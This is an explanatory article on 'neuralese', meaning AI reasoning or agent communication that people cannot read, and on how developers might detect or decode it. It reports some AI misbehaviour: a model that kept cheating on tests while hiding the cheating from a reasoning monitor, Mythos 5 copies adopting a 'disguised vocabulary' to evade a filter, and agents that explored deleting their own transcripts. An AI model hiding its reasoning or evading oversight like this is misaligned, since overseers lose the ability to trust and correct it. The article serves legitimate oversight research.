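# Could an AI system's internal language become unreadable to its developers, and how would they find out?

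## What would an AI language that people cannot read be?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Between input and output, it works entirely in numbers, which nobody can read the way they read a sentence. People who want to know what a model is doing therefore rely heavily on what it writes, including the reasoning text that many recent models produce before they answer. "Neuralese" is the usual name for AI reasoning or communication in a form that people cannot read, though writers disagree about how much the name covers. Understanding an output is different from understanding how the model produced it, and a developer may fail at either.

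### From a question to an answer

When a user asks a language model "What is 23 × 17?", software first cuts the question into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads and writes. Each token then becomes a list of numbers, which the model sends through a stack of layers. Every layer recalculates each list, drawing in information from earlier tokens. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the question mark to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. To write the next token, the model makes another pass, over the question plus the token it has just written.

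A model can do only a limited number of steps that depend on each other in one pass. To multiply 23 by 17, a person might multiply 23 by 10 to get 230, multiply 23 by 7 to get 161, and add the two to get 391. The addition needs both products, so within one pass it must happen in a later layer than the multiplications. A large model may manage a calculation this short, but a long enough one needs more layers than the model has. The model can get around this limit by using a chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. Once it has written "23 × 7 = 161", the 161 is part of its input, and the next pass can use it from the first layer.

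Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers have a chance to monitor an AI system's reasoning because sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through written text at some point. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier AI systems, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through written tokens.

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, does not have to be in English. Models write English because they first learn to predict huge quantities of human text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the stored numbers that govern its calculations) so that the choices behind high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, a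 correct answer reached through gibberish earns the same reward as one reached through clear arithmetic. Korbak and colleagues liken the chain of thought in this kind of training to the model's activations, since training shapes both only through what they contribute to the final answer. They judged in 2025 that the habit of using words as people do was still strong enough to keep the reasoning understandable by default, but warned that much more reinforcement learning might weaken it.

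### Five places for an unreadable code

The multiplication is simple enough to show where such a code could sit.

| Place | What carries the code | What it might look like for 23 × 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Numbers inside a forward pass | A pattern of numbers that stands for 161 before the model has written anything |
| Latent reasoning | Vectors (lists of numbers) that go back into the model in place of tokens | The model carries 230 and 161 forward as vectors and writes only "391" |
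| Written reasoning | Tokens in the chain of thought | "dorn 161" where a person would write "23 × 7 = 161" |
| Messages between agents | Vectors or text that one AI system sends to another | One agent multiplies, another adds, and they exchange marks that no person chose |
| Ordinary words | Familiar words with a shifted meaning | "Green" comes to mean that a second agent has checked the sum |

Every language model is partly unreadable from the start because of its activations, the numbers it computes internally. This is true even if its written reasoning is perfectly plain. The amount of reasoning a model does in its activations without writing it out can change.

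Latent reasoning would keep more of a model's reasoning in its activations. In the ordinary loop, only the chosen token goes back into the model, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information. An activation made of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A model need not use all that capacity, but the difference explains why latent reasoning is attractive. Linch wrote in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (2 September 2026) that the theoretical benefits had hardly materialised and that no publicly available model was known to reason this way. Linch also relayed a leak, first reported by The Information, that OpenAI's then unreleased Astra model may run some of its internal layers in a loop of this kind while still needing a written chain of thought to reason well.

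Agents can exchange vectors too, and a company may build such an unreadable channel on purpose, for speed. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text, and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

Text can become strange without anyone intending it, as in the odd reasoning text of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or the codes that agents invent among themselves. A familiar word whose meaning has shifted is the hardest case to notice, because the text looks normal. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated town of AI agents that used "clean null" for a claim that had been properly tested and had shown no effect. One agent then turned the phrase into a result code in a grading tool. Anyone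 can read the two words, but a reader has to find out what the tool counts as a proper test to know what the code means.

### Four failures that look alike

Suppose a developer opens the log for 23 × 17 and finds "dorn 230 ilex 161 dorn 391". The text is not legible, meaning that the developer cannot follow it, but it may record the calculation exactly.

Suppose the log shows the schoolbook steps, but the model copied 391 from an answer key in its files. Every line is legible and the arithmetic is right, but the account is unfaithful because it does not match the process that produced the answer. The log might instead contain only "391" because the model did the work in its activations and wrote none of it down. In deliberate concealment, a model shapes or withholds text so that its overseers will not learn what it is doing.

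These problems need different remedies, though people often treat them as one. A dictionary that defined "dorn" would help with the garbled log but not with the answer-key log. A test of readability would miss the problem in the answer-key log, because that text is easy to follow. Korbak and colleagues therefore propose separate measurements. One has a second model rate how clear and coherent the reasoning is. Another measures how well a model performs when it cannot write any reasoning. A third changes the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. If a researcher changes 161 to 171 and the model now answers 401, it was using that line. If it still answers 391, it may not have been using the line, or it may have spotted the mistake.

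In the answer-key case, the developer understands the output completely but is wrong about where it came from. Conversely, someone who built two small networks can trace every multiplication that one of them used to compute a message and still have no idea what the message means.

### Why a code can work without being readable

The philosopher David Lewis explained how that can happen in his 1969 book *Convention*. One of his examples is Paul Revere and the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston. The sexton could see which way the British troops were coming and Revere could not, so they agreed that the sexton would hang one lantern if the troops came by land and two if they came by sea. Two for land and one for sea would have worked equally well.

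Lewis made this into a general game. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an action, and both players gain if the action suits the state. With two states, two signals and two actions, exactly two codes work every time, and they differ only in which signal stands for which state. With *n* of each, there are *n*! such codes, or 3,628,800 for ten states. Nothing about a lantern or a sound favours one code over another. A signal has its meaning only because the sender uses it one way and the receiver responds to match. Lewis called such a pattern a convention, which people keep to because others do and which could have been different.

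Agents that learn to communicate through reinforcement learning are in much the same position. They are rewarded for succeeding together, so they can settle on any code that works, whether or not a person could follow it. The game also suggests how an outsider might break the code. A spy who recorded both the number of lanterns each night and where the troops went would need very few nights to learn what the lanterns meant, but a record of the lanterns alone would never reveal it.

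### The word "neuralese"

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, took the second spy's approach. They studied pairs of neural agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors, and suggested calling this artificial language neuralese. In one game, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The cars might have been reporting their coordinates at every step, or only announcing when they entered and left the crossing. Either would prevent a collision, and the researchers couldn't tell which it was from the vectors alone.

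With no bilingual speakers to learn from, they defined the meaning of a message as the belief it ought to produce in a listener. Write *s* for what the speaker sees, *c* for what the listener sees and *z* for the message. The belief is then a probability distribution over what the speaker might be seeing:

β(*z*, *c*) = *p*(*s* | *z*, *c*)

Bayes' rule gives this distribution from a record of which messages speakers send in which situations. To translate a vector *z*, the method searches for the human phrase *z*′ whose belief distribution lies closest to that of *z*, averaged over the situations in which the two are likely to occur. It measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

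Andreas and colleagues also considered defining a message's meaning as whatever it makes the listener do. A small example shows why they rejected this definition. One language has a name for each of three shapes. Another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. The closest translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in this set of shapes only "few" is sure to make the listener pull the correct lever. A translator who cared only about results would say "few", and the listener would pull the correct lever but hold a false belief about the shape. The researchers wanted people to form true beliefs about the agents, so they matched beliefs instead. They also proved that, in a simplified version of the game, this reduces the listener's reward only a little. If the average divergence is at most *D*,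 a rational listener's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by no more than √(2*D*). A divergence of 0.02 therefore lowers it by at most 0.2.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, later used "neuralese" for the vectors a single model passes back to itself to reason for longer, rather than for messages between agents. Linch uses the word only in that sense. A 2025 research agenda that Baronchelli cites distinguishes neuralese from "encoded reasoning", which covers drift in a model's language, messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and alien forms of reasoning. The garbled log for 23 × 17 would not count as neuralese under that usage, though it would in much other writing.

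Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a policy report of 8 December 2026, gives the broadest definition of neuralese. In Baronchelli's wording, it means AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from humans or unintelligible to them. This covers garbled text, vectors and reasoning that a model never writes down. The definition may suit lawmakers, who care more that oversight has failed than how it failed. It is too broad for investigators, because a report that a system "uses neuralese" could describe several different faults. The term can also miss a fault, because it does not usually cover plain-looking words, such as "clean null", that have acquired a private meaning.

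Most of Microsoft's report concerns matters other than neuralese. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists the company's five requests to US lawmakers, which range from legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities to closer international collaboration. Microsoft wants government testing of the most advanced models to be mandatory before release. Baronchelli reports that, on neuralese, the company argues developers should give agents more autonomy in research only if people can monitor them. It quotes its own draft code of conduct: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." The draft forbids Microsoft's models to reason in neuralese or to use it with other AI systems. The company does not consider readable text sufficient, and also asks for independent evidence of what agents do. It points to the agents that broke into Hugging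 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, which had looked into how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further in a blog post published with the report, writing that agents are already talking to one another in neuralese. There is little public evidence for this. Researchers have seen such communication in controlled experiments, but as Scribner points out, Smith did not say which agents do it or how widespread it is.

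## Why does a model's written reasoning become hard to read?

When reinforcement learning rewards only a model's results, the wording of its reasoning can drift, and length limits push it towards shorthand. Developers have reported examples since early 2025. One of the most extreme comes from a card puzzle that Anthropic used to train Claude Mythos 5.

### How the wording drifts

A model's written reasoning starts out readable, before any drift, because in pretraining the model learns to predict human text, including textbooks, worked solutions and people thinking aloud on forums. A freshly pretrained model that starts on 23 × 17 will therefore give a fairly high probability to "23 × 7 = 161" and almost none to "dorn 161".

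Reinforcement learning then changes those probabilities. In a simple version, the software compares an attempt's score, *R*, with *b*, the average score for attempts at the same problem, and moves the model's weights in the direction

(*R* − *b*) · Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of *p* fastest. The factor (*R* − *b*) is the same for every token in the attempt. So if "dorn 161" appears in a successful attempt, training makes both "dorn" and "161" more likely, even though only the number helped.

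Training makes a useless word more likely when it appears in a successful attempt and less likely when it appears in a failed one. These effects would cancel out over infinitely many attempts, but training is finite, so the word's probability drifts randomly. Genes that don't affect survival become more or less common by chance in much the same way. Grading only the final answer does not push the wording back towards English.

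Some strange wording spreads because training rewards brevity. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, minus a penalty of 0.001 for every token. A correct answer reached with 400 tokens of explanation then scores 0.6, while one reached with 100 tokens of shorthand scores 0.9. Training will favour the shorthand, which will first drop the articles, full sentences and reminders that a human reader needs and the model may not. A hard limit on tokens has a similar effect on long tasks, because an attempt written in full sentences may run out of room before it reaches an answer.

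Odd text is probably also more common in long reasoning. Language models continue text in the style of what came before, so one strange phrase makes another more likely, and the effect can build up over a long passage. Reasoning text doesn't have to follow a strict syntax or be understandable to people, which probably makes odd text more common there than in tool calls or replies. A tool call (a command the model sends to another program) fails if its syntax is wrong, and developers usually reward replies that people can understand.

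### Mixed languages and "watchers"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is nearly a pure test of this mechanism. Developers usually show a model examples of good reasoning before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step and rewarded its pretrained model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and mixed languages within a single chain of thought. The model had learned from large amounts of both Chinese and English, and a correct answer earned the same reward whichever language the reasoning used.

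OpenAI's o3 model reasoned in English but used some words oddly. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The researchers read o3's raw reasoning and kept finding words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage", "illusions" and "watchers" in places where their usual meanings didn't fit. "Watchers" seemed to refer to whoever might be checking the model's work, but others were harder to interpret. To work out what o3 meant by "overshadow", a reader would need many passages that contain the word and a record of what the model did after each.

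### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic (2026) described a stranger case in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards.

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts from many points during training. Illegible reasoning turned up during long attempts in a few training environments. The model began using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, but typically returned to normal writing shortly before it called a tool or answered a person.

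The card puzzle produced the least readable text, and the most of it. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but in most attempts with long reasoning, the language gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic reports this pattern without explaining it, but the mechanism above would roughly predict it. The odd text increased as the reasoning got longer and stopped where the model had to write something for a program or a person to read.

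The review may have missed all but the worst illegible passages, because a model that summarises a transcript may turn jargon into fluent English. Anthropic also gives no figure for how much of the reasoning in training was illegible.

A second source of evidence is Anthropic's automated audit, in which one model puts the model under study through about 2,900 sessions of simulated situations and another model scores the transcripts. Mythos 5 scored clearly worse for illegible thinking than Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. It scored about the same as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much better than Sonnet 4.6, for unfaithful thinking, which is reasoning that would give a reader the wrong idea about the reply.

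Most of the difficult text was only slightly hard to read. Anthropic describes it as dense, full of jargon or telegraphic, with rare passages that are almost completely illegible. In one transcript from the audit, the model was looking into apparent tampering with its experiment files. It subtracted 993 from 1000 to get 7, saw that this matched a backup file, and wrote ".bak证明 original dead=7". The two Chinese characters mean "prove", and with "proves" in their place the note reads as ordinary, hurried English.

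The model did not completely return to normal writing before it replied to users. Internal and external testers complained that its replies were hard to follow in places, and said that it volunteered less explanation of its work.

### Reading the card puzzle

Anthropic published a passage from the card puzzle as an extreme example. It looks like noise, with strings of playing cards, arrows and skulls joined by hyphens. Anthropic does not name the game or translate the passage, so what follows is an interpretation.

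The notation fits FreeCell, a solitaire game in which all 52 cards lie face up in eight columns. A player can move a card onto one of the opposite colour that is one rank higher, or put it in a spare space called a cell. There are usually four cells, and a player who fills them all is often stuck.

| In the text | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| t1, t2, … t8 | The eight columns |
| t1-dig | Removing cards from column 1 to reach those underneath |
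| K♣→t2 | Move the king of clubs to column 2, once it is empty |
| ⟸ | Depends on |
| 9♥-window | The period during which the nine of hearts takes up a cell |
| 💀 | This line of play fails |

With these few entries, a reader can follow one of the plans almost step by step. The model writes "{6♠}+2", which seems to mean that the six of spades is in a cell and two cells are free. Digging into column 1 puts the nine of hearts in a cell, and the note becomes "{6♠ 9♥}+1". Digging into column 2 adds the four of clubs, and the model writes "FULL", so this puzzle must have three cells, one fewer than usual. An earlier plan would have needed four cells at once, which explains a line that looked like pure agitation, in which the model lists four cards followed by "FOUR" and four skulls.

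The model next has to remove cards from column 6. It writes that the nine of diamonds and the eight of spades can go onto the ten of clubs, and marks this move with a tick because it needs no cell. The eight of hearts needs a cell, and none is left. The model writes "verdammt", German for "damn". It then considers removing cards from column 6 before column 2, finds that this leaves no place for the jack of diamonds, and ends by writing in capital letters.

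Checking whether the moves are legal is a rough test of this reading. The passage contains six different moves of one card, or a short run of cards, onto another, and all six obey the rule about rank and colour. Two cards picked at random would obey it less than 4% of the time, so most of the text is about the puzzle.

A reader who knows the game can work out most of the model's claims, but parts remain obscure. The model refers several times to moving a "chunk" onto the king of clubs, but the cards in it aren't listed in this passage. The two of clubs is expected to leave its cell "only at crack", which could mean several things. Without the layout of the cards, nobody can check whether the claims are right, including the claim that the eight of hearts had nowhere else to go.

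### Shorthand, leftovers or new vocabulary

Compression could explain some features of such text, but not all of them. The arrows and the running tally of cells fit a lot of planning into little space, and a person solving the puzzle on paper might write something similar. But pressure to save tokens would have removed the repeated skulls, since four give the model no more information than one. It would also have removed the hyphens used in place of spaces. They probably make the passage longer, because many tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) fold a space into the word that follows but often give a hyphen its own token.

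A different explanation is that the oddities are leftover habits that happened to be present in successful attempts and that nothing in training discouraged. The scream and the rows of skulls look like leftovers, but the tally does not, since the model goes on to use it.

Experiments can show better than reading can whether illegible reasoning is useful to a model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning. The illegible parts evidently contained something useful. Yet when Jose sampled many attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more or less likely to be correct. The most likely explanation is that the illegible parts contained useful steps that the model could have written in plain words.

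The third explanation is new vocabulary. In the card puzzle, the model gives the ordinary words "window", "dig", "seat" and "drain" special senses and uses them fairly consistently. Players of any game develop words like these. This is the easiest kind of strangeness to deal with, because a reader who knows the game needs only a short glossary to follow the text. Interpreting o3's "overshadow" is harder, because there is no rulebook to test a guess against.

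The card-puzzle text is probably mostly working notes in shorthand, with a small special vocabulary and some habits that serve no purpose. Anthropic chose the passage because it was extreme, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. On more ordinary problems, the important steps were still readable. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 mathematics and physics questions that have only a few known routes to the answer, and had another model look for one of those routes in the reasoning behind each correct answer. The second model found one about as often as it did for other recent Claude models.

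Occasionally a model changes its wording on purpose. Anthropic describes one incident in which several copies of Mythos 5, working on mathematics problems, were accidentally given the same folder and began shutting down each other's programs. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was shutting down the programs because of keywords in their reasoning, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Drift cannot explain that decision, but the episode was a rare accident, and odd wording is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

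### Did later models improve?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, compares illegible thinking in four models, using about 4,100 audit sessions for each. Claude Opus 5, from July, had the lowest score for illegible thinking. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The comparison is sound within that audit, but its scores aren't comparable with those from June because Anthropic had changed both the scenarios and the judge. The new judge was Mythos 5 itself. Text in its own style may be easier for it to follow than for a person, so the scores may understate how hard the text is for people to read.

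Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the next version, reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. That helps users, who had complained about dense writing. But it is weak evidence that the models' reasoning is easier to read, since Mythos 5 could reason in gibberish and then write a readable reply within one attempt.

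Reasoning that is easier to read isn't necessarily easier to oversee, either. Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its reasoning more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, which it sometimes surpasses. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1's reasoning may be harder to monitor. The model's control improved between June and September, the same period in which its reasoning became easier to read.

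### What the remedies cost

DeepSeek first trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of readable worked examples. During reinforcement learning, it then added a second reward to discourage language mixing, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. If that language was English, a chain of thought with 90 English words out of 100 would earn 0.9 on top of the reward for a correct answer. The language became more consistent, but DeepSeek found that performance fell slightly, a loss it considered acceptable.

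That reward measures very little of what makes text readable. The odd words o3 uses are all English, so a passage containing only "disclaim overshadow vantage" would receive the full reward.

A developer could instead ask a second model to score each chain of thought for clarity. This would catch more, but the model would have to write more, because clear text is longer. In the earlier example, a readable explanation used four times as many tokens as the shorthand. A more serious problem is that the model learns to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. OpenAI researchers reported an example of where this can lead in March 2025. A model they were training on programming tasks sometimes cheated on the tests and wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When the researchers penalised attempts whose reasoning revealed cheating, the model learned to go on cheating without mentioning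 it.

OpenAI penalized the model for the content of its reasoning. A reward for style alone should do less damage, but style and content are difficult to separate. A grader scoring for clarity will tend to rate a tidy argument above one that includes false starts and second thoughts. A model trained on its scores may learn to leave out the false starts and second thoughts, even though an overseer might have learned more from the untidy version.

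For this reason, some developers try to keep graders from seeing any reasoning text. Anthropic discloses that technical errors nonetheless let graders see the chain of thought in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes. It then checked for harm, partly by testing how well the model could follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. In the UK AI Security Institute's version of this test, Mythos 5 followed the instructions 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos Preview. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can leave a word out of its reasoning on request may also be able to leave out a plan. The three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the errors affected Mythos 5's score.

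Keeping graders away also doesn't stop the wording from drifting. It only protects the reasoning from pressure to look good. Developers can slow the drift with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's current probabilities and those it had before reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages "dorn" because the original model would hardly ever have written it. It also discourages any other unfamiliar step, including a new method that works, so a penalty strong enough to preserve plain English may limit what the model learns from the training.

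Another option is to leave training unchanged and have a second model expand the shorthand into full sentences. This doesn't change the original reasoning, but the accuracy of the expansion depends on how well the second model interprets the task. In the card puzzle, a second model that assumed the usual four cells would treat "FULL" after three cards as a mistake.

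## Do AI agents working together invent languages that people cannot follow?

In several experiments, agents working together have invented codes that they can use but people can't read at sight. An outsider with the transcripts who knew the task could probably learn most of these codes, though some would take much longer than others. When a model reasons alone, its wording can drift because nobody else has to understand it, whereas a message between agents is useful only if the recipient can act on it.

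### Facebook's negotiating bots

In June 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI research lab published *Deal or No Deal?*, a study of chatbots that haggled over books, hats and balls. Each bot was given its own private values for the items, which totaled 10 points for the whole pool. Both bots scored zero if they failed to agree on a split. They first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the value of the deals they made.

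When the researchers let both bots keep learning, their English became garbled. In one famous exchange, one bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating the last two words, while the other replied "i can i i everything else". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told reporters that the bots were not rewarded for using English. He suggested that repetition could work as a code, like saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

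The researchers addressed this by letting only one of the two bots continue learning. The other was left unchanged after it had been trained to imitate people, so the learning bot had to keep communicating with it in something close to ordinary English.

A few weeks later, newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm because it had invented a secret language. The researchers had changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and their paper mentioned the problem in a single sentence. The repetition may have been a useless habit, like the rows of skulls in the card puzzle, though reporters assumed it meant something. The logs record each bot's values and the final split, so an outsider could start by checking whether bots that repeated themselves more also claimed more items.

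### When an invented code has reusable parts

The Facebook bots started from English, but most research on emergent communication (how agents develop a code because they need one) starts with meaningless symbols. The usual experiment is a referential game, in which a speaker sends a message so that a listener can identify what the speaker saw. Some of the resulting codes are compositional, meaning that their messages combine reusable parts, as "red square" does in English. Others are lookup tables, with an unrelated signal for each object.

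An outsider can learn a compositional code much faster than a lookup table. Suppose eight objects differ in colour, shape and size, with two options for each, and the outsider sees every message next to the object it refers to. If the code is a lookup table, the outsider has to see all eight objects named, which takes about 22 random messages on average. If each position in the message stands for one feature, and the outsider suspects this, the average is about five. With ten features there are 1,024 objects, and the averages rise to roughly 7,700 messages for the lookup table and eight for the compositional code.

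Agents don't usually invent compositional codes, which build messages from reusable parts, by themselves. In 2017, OpenAI's *learning to communicate* described agents that often invented codes without such parts. Some repeated a single symbol with pauses, like Morse code, until the researchers slightly penalized every utterance. Satwik Kottur and colleagues reported a similar problem that year in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog*. When the answering agent had a separate word for each of 64 objects, it didn't need to describe them by their features. A clean compositional code appeared only after the researchers cut that agent's vocabulary to four words and erased its memory between questions.

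Having to teach newcomers also helps. In experiments with people, Simon Kirby, a linguist at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleagues passed invented languages down chains of learners. They concluded that reusable parts emerge when a language has to be easy to learn and precise enough to tell objects apart. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) applied similar pressures to neural networks by regularly replacing some agents with untrained ones and drawing partners at random from a population, so that each agent had to understand many partners, which requires a simpler code.

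*Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) found that when language models were the players, languages that began without structure gained some. Passing these languages to new generations made them easier to learn, but could also eventually leave one word covering too many things. An outsider who had learned such a language would still not know which of those things a message meant.

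An outsider can also misread what the messages describe. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found in 2018 that agents trained to identify photographs could do the same task with patches of random noise. The agents' messages therefore probably described low-level visual properties, even where a person would have guessed "dog" or "car".

### An alien patient and a five-character instruction

Agents built on today's language models start out fluent in English, so they need a reason to stop using it. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens in *GlossoGen*, using a platform of the same name that keeps agents in a closed environment and records everything they do. Schmidt Sciences, whose pilot programme produced the platform, describes two of its tasks in the post *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026).

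In the main task, an alien called a Veyru is dangerously ill. A stranger can see its symptoms but doesn't know Veyru medicine, so the stranger calls a doctor who does but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse if the two take too long to communicate. In the other task, a game called Spot the Differences, agents also moved away from ordinary English over repeated rounds.

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent's instruction to another shrank from an English sentence of 151 characters to five characters, "@D8fB". The second agent understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

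Such codes appeared only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on the strongest models, and had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could discuss their strategy and agree on conventions. Developers should keep records of any such discussion, because it may explain what the code means if the agents hold it in English.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as incomprehensible to humans, but they also found them compositional. Agents could form new words from existing parts by rule, as English speakers form "rebook" from "book". That should make the codes much easier to learn than to read at first sight. New agents did learn them from usage alone, including agents on weaker models that could not have invented a code themselves. This is encouraging for human investigators, but it doesn't prove that a person could learn a code from transcripts,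 because the new agents could try out messages and see what happened, which someone reading an old log can't do.

The researchers were unsure whether to call the result a new language or coded English. If every part of "@D8fB" stands for an English word or phrase, a glossary would turn it back into a sentence. A new language might instead divide up symptoms and treatments in ways that English doesn't, so a translator would have to explain its categories as well as its symbols. The agents' models learned from human text and first solved the task in English, so the code more likely started as coded English. It could become less like English if later agents kept changing it.

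The efficiency that led these agents away from English also saves developers money, and some researchers pursue it deliberately. *When LLMs Develop Languages*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a method in which several agents invent compact symbol systems for reasoning. The method keeps the systems that produce correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them.

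Developers can also design a code so that people can inspect it. *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026) describes agents from universities in Brussels and Namur that invented vocabularies for 37 datasets, from the chemistry of wine to exoplanets. The system links each word to a typical example in the sensor data, so an outsider can look up what the word refers to.

### How well people read models' codes

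Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (January 2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested people and models on the same messages. A sender described one of ten images, and a receiver had to pick it out. The researchers told the sender to use ordinary language, invent an efficient code, or invent a covert code that an uninformed overseer would not understand. Of the four models they used, OpenAI's GPT-4o performed best.

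Models sometimes invented words without being asked to create a code. When GPT-4o had to describe a picture in a single word, it came up with "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" for photographs, and "Zylo" for an arrangement of geometric objects. It almost never invented words when it could use two or more.

Fifteen people then tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's messages. Neither they nor the models in this comparison had seen its dictionary.

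| Who read the message | Ordinary English, up to five words | Efficient code, one word | Covert code, up to five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Average of the four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |

GPT-4o's lead over people grew from 12 percentage points with ordinary English to 28 with the efficient code and 22 with the covert one. Another copy of the sender's model evidently had an advantage in interpreting the sender's messages. But people did about as well as the average model, so this doesn't show that models in general have a language people can't follow. Accuracy with the efficient code also fell partly because each message was only one word long.

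The dictionary made more difference than who was reading. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL model identified 27% of the flags from GPT-4o's covert messages without the dictionary and 94% with it. Carmeli and colleagues didn't give people the dictionary, but many entries would be easy for them to use. In one covert message, "Hum-Neb-Act-Hit-Out-Vel-Kri" describes a person hitting a baseball outdoors. "Hum", "Hit" and "Out" are nearly English, and the three opaque parts are colours.

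People had no chance to learn a code, so the human scores measure how well they guess an unfamiliar one. The sender made its code for one set of ten images, and the next round used a different set. Someone who had watched a pair reuse one code for 50 rounds might have done far better. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at both inventing and breaking codes.

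### What agents remember

Agents need somewhere to store a code if they are to keep it for a long time. In *From Signals to Structure* (July 2026), Talebirad, Redman and colleagues gave pairs of agents different kinds of memory and had them play a signalling game of the kind David Lewis described. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each of 200 rounds, they saw four objects from a pool of eight, and the sender used a short string of letters to identify one of them to the receiver. A receiver that guessed at random would be right 25% of the time.

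All the agents could see their last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after every round. With 25 possible strings, pairs with notebooks averaged 87% in the last 50 rounds, compared with 75% for pairs without. With 64 strings, the averages were 76% and 58%. In a follow-up run with 64 strings, giving agents without notebooks a history of 40 rounds instead of 20 made no difference.

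Pairs did poorly when there were exactly as many strings as objects. With eight of each, they averaged only 54%, with or without notebooks. If the sender used one string for two objects early on, there was no surplus string to repair the code with, and the pair often remained stuck. The study used one model and only a few runs of most versions, so the exact figures could easily change, but both problems would affect an outsider as well as the agents.

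Most pairs settled on lookup tables, which are slow to learn from messages alone. But a developer who could read the agents' notebooks might not need to decode the messages. One sender had written "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" in its notebook, along with a rule for combining the letters. The notes that help agents keep up a private code can also record what the code means, so developers should save the notes as well as the messages.

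Even an accurate dictionary of the agents' strings can go out of date, because some senders gave an existing string to a different object partway through the game. This confused their partners and would also mislead an investigator who had worked out the code from earlier rounds. Agents also used the same string for several objects and relied on the receiver to tell which one was among the four on view. Without a record of those four objects, an investigator could know every object a string might refer to and still not know which one the sender meant.

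### The simulated towns

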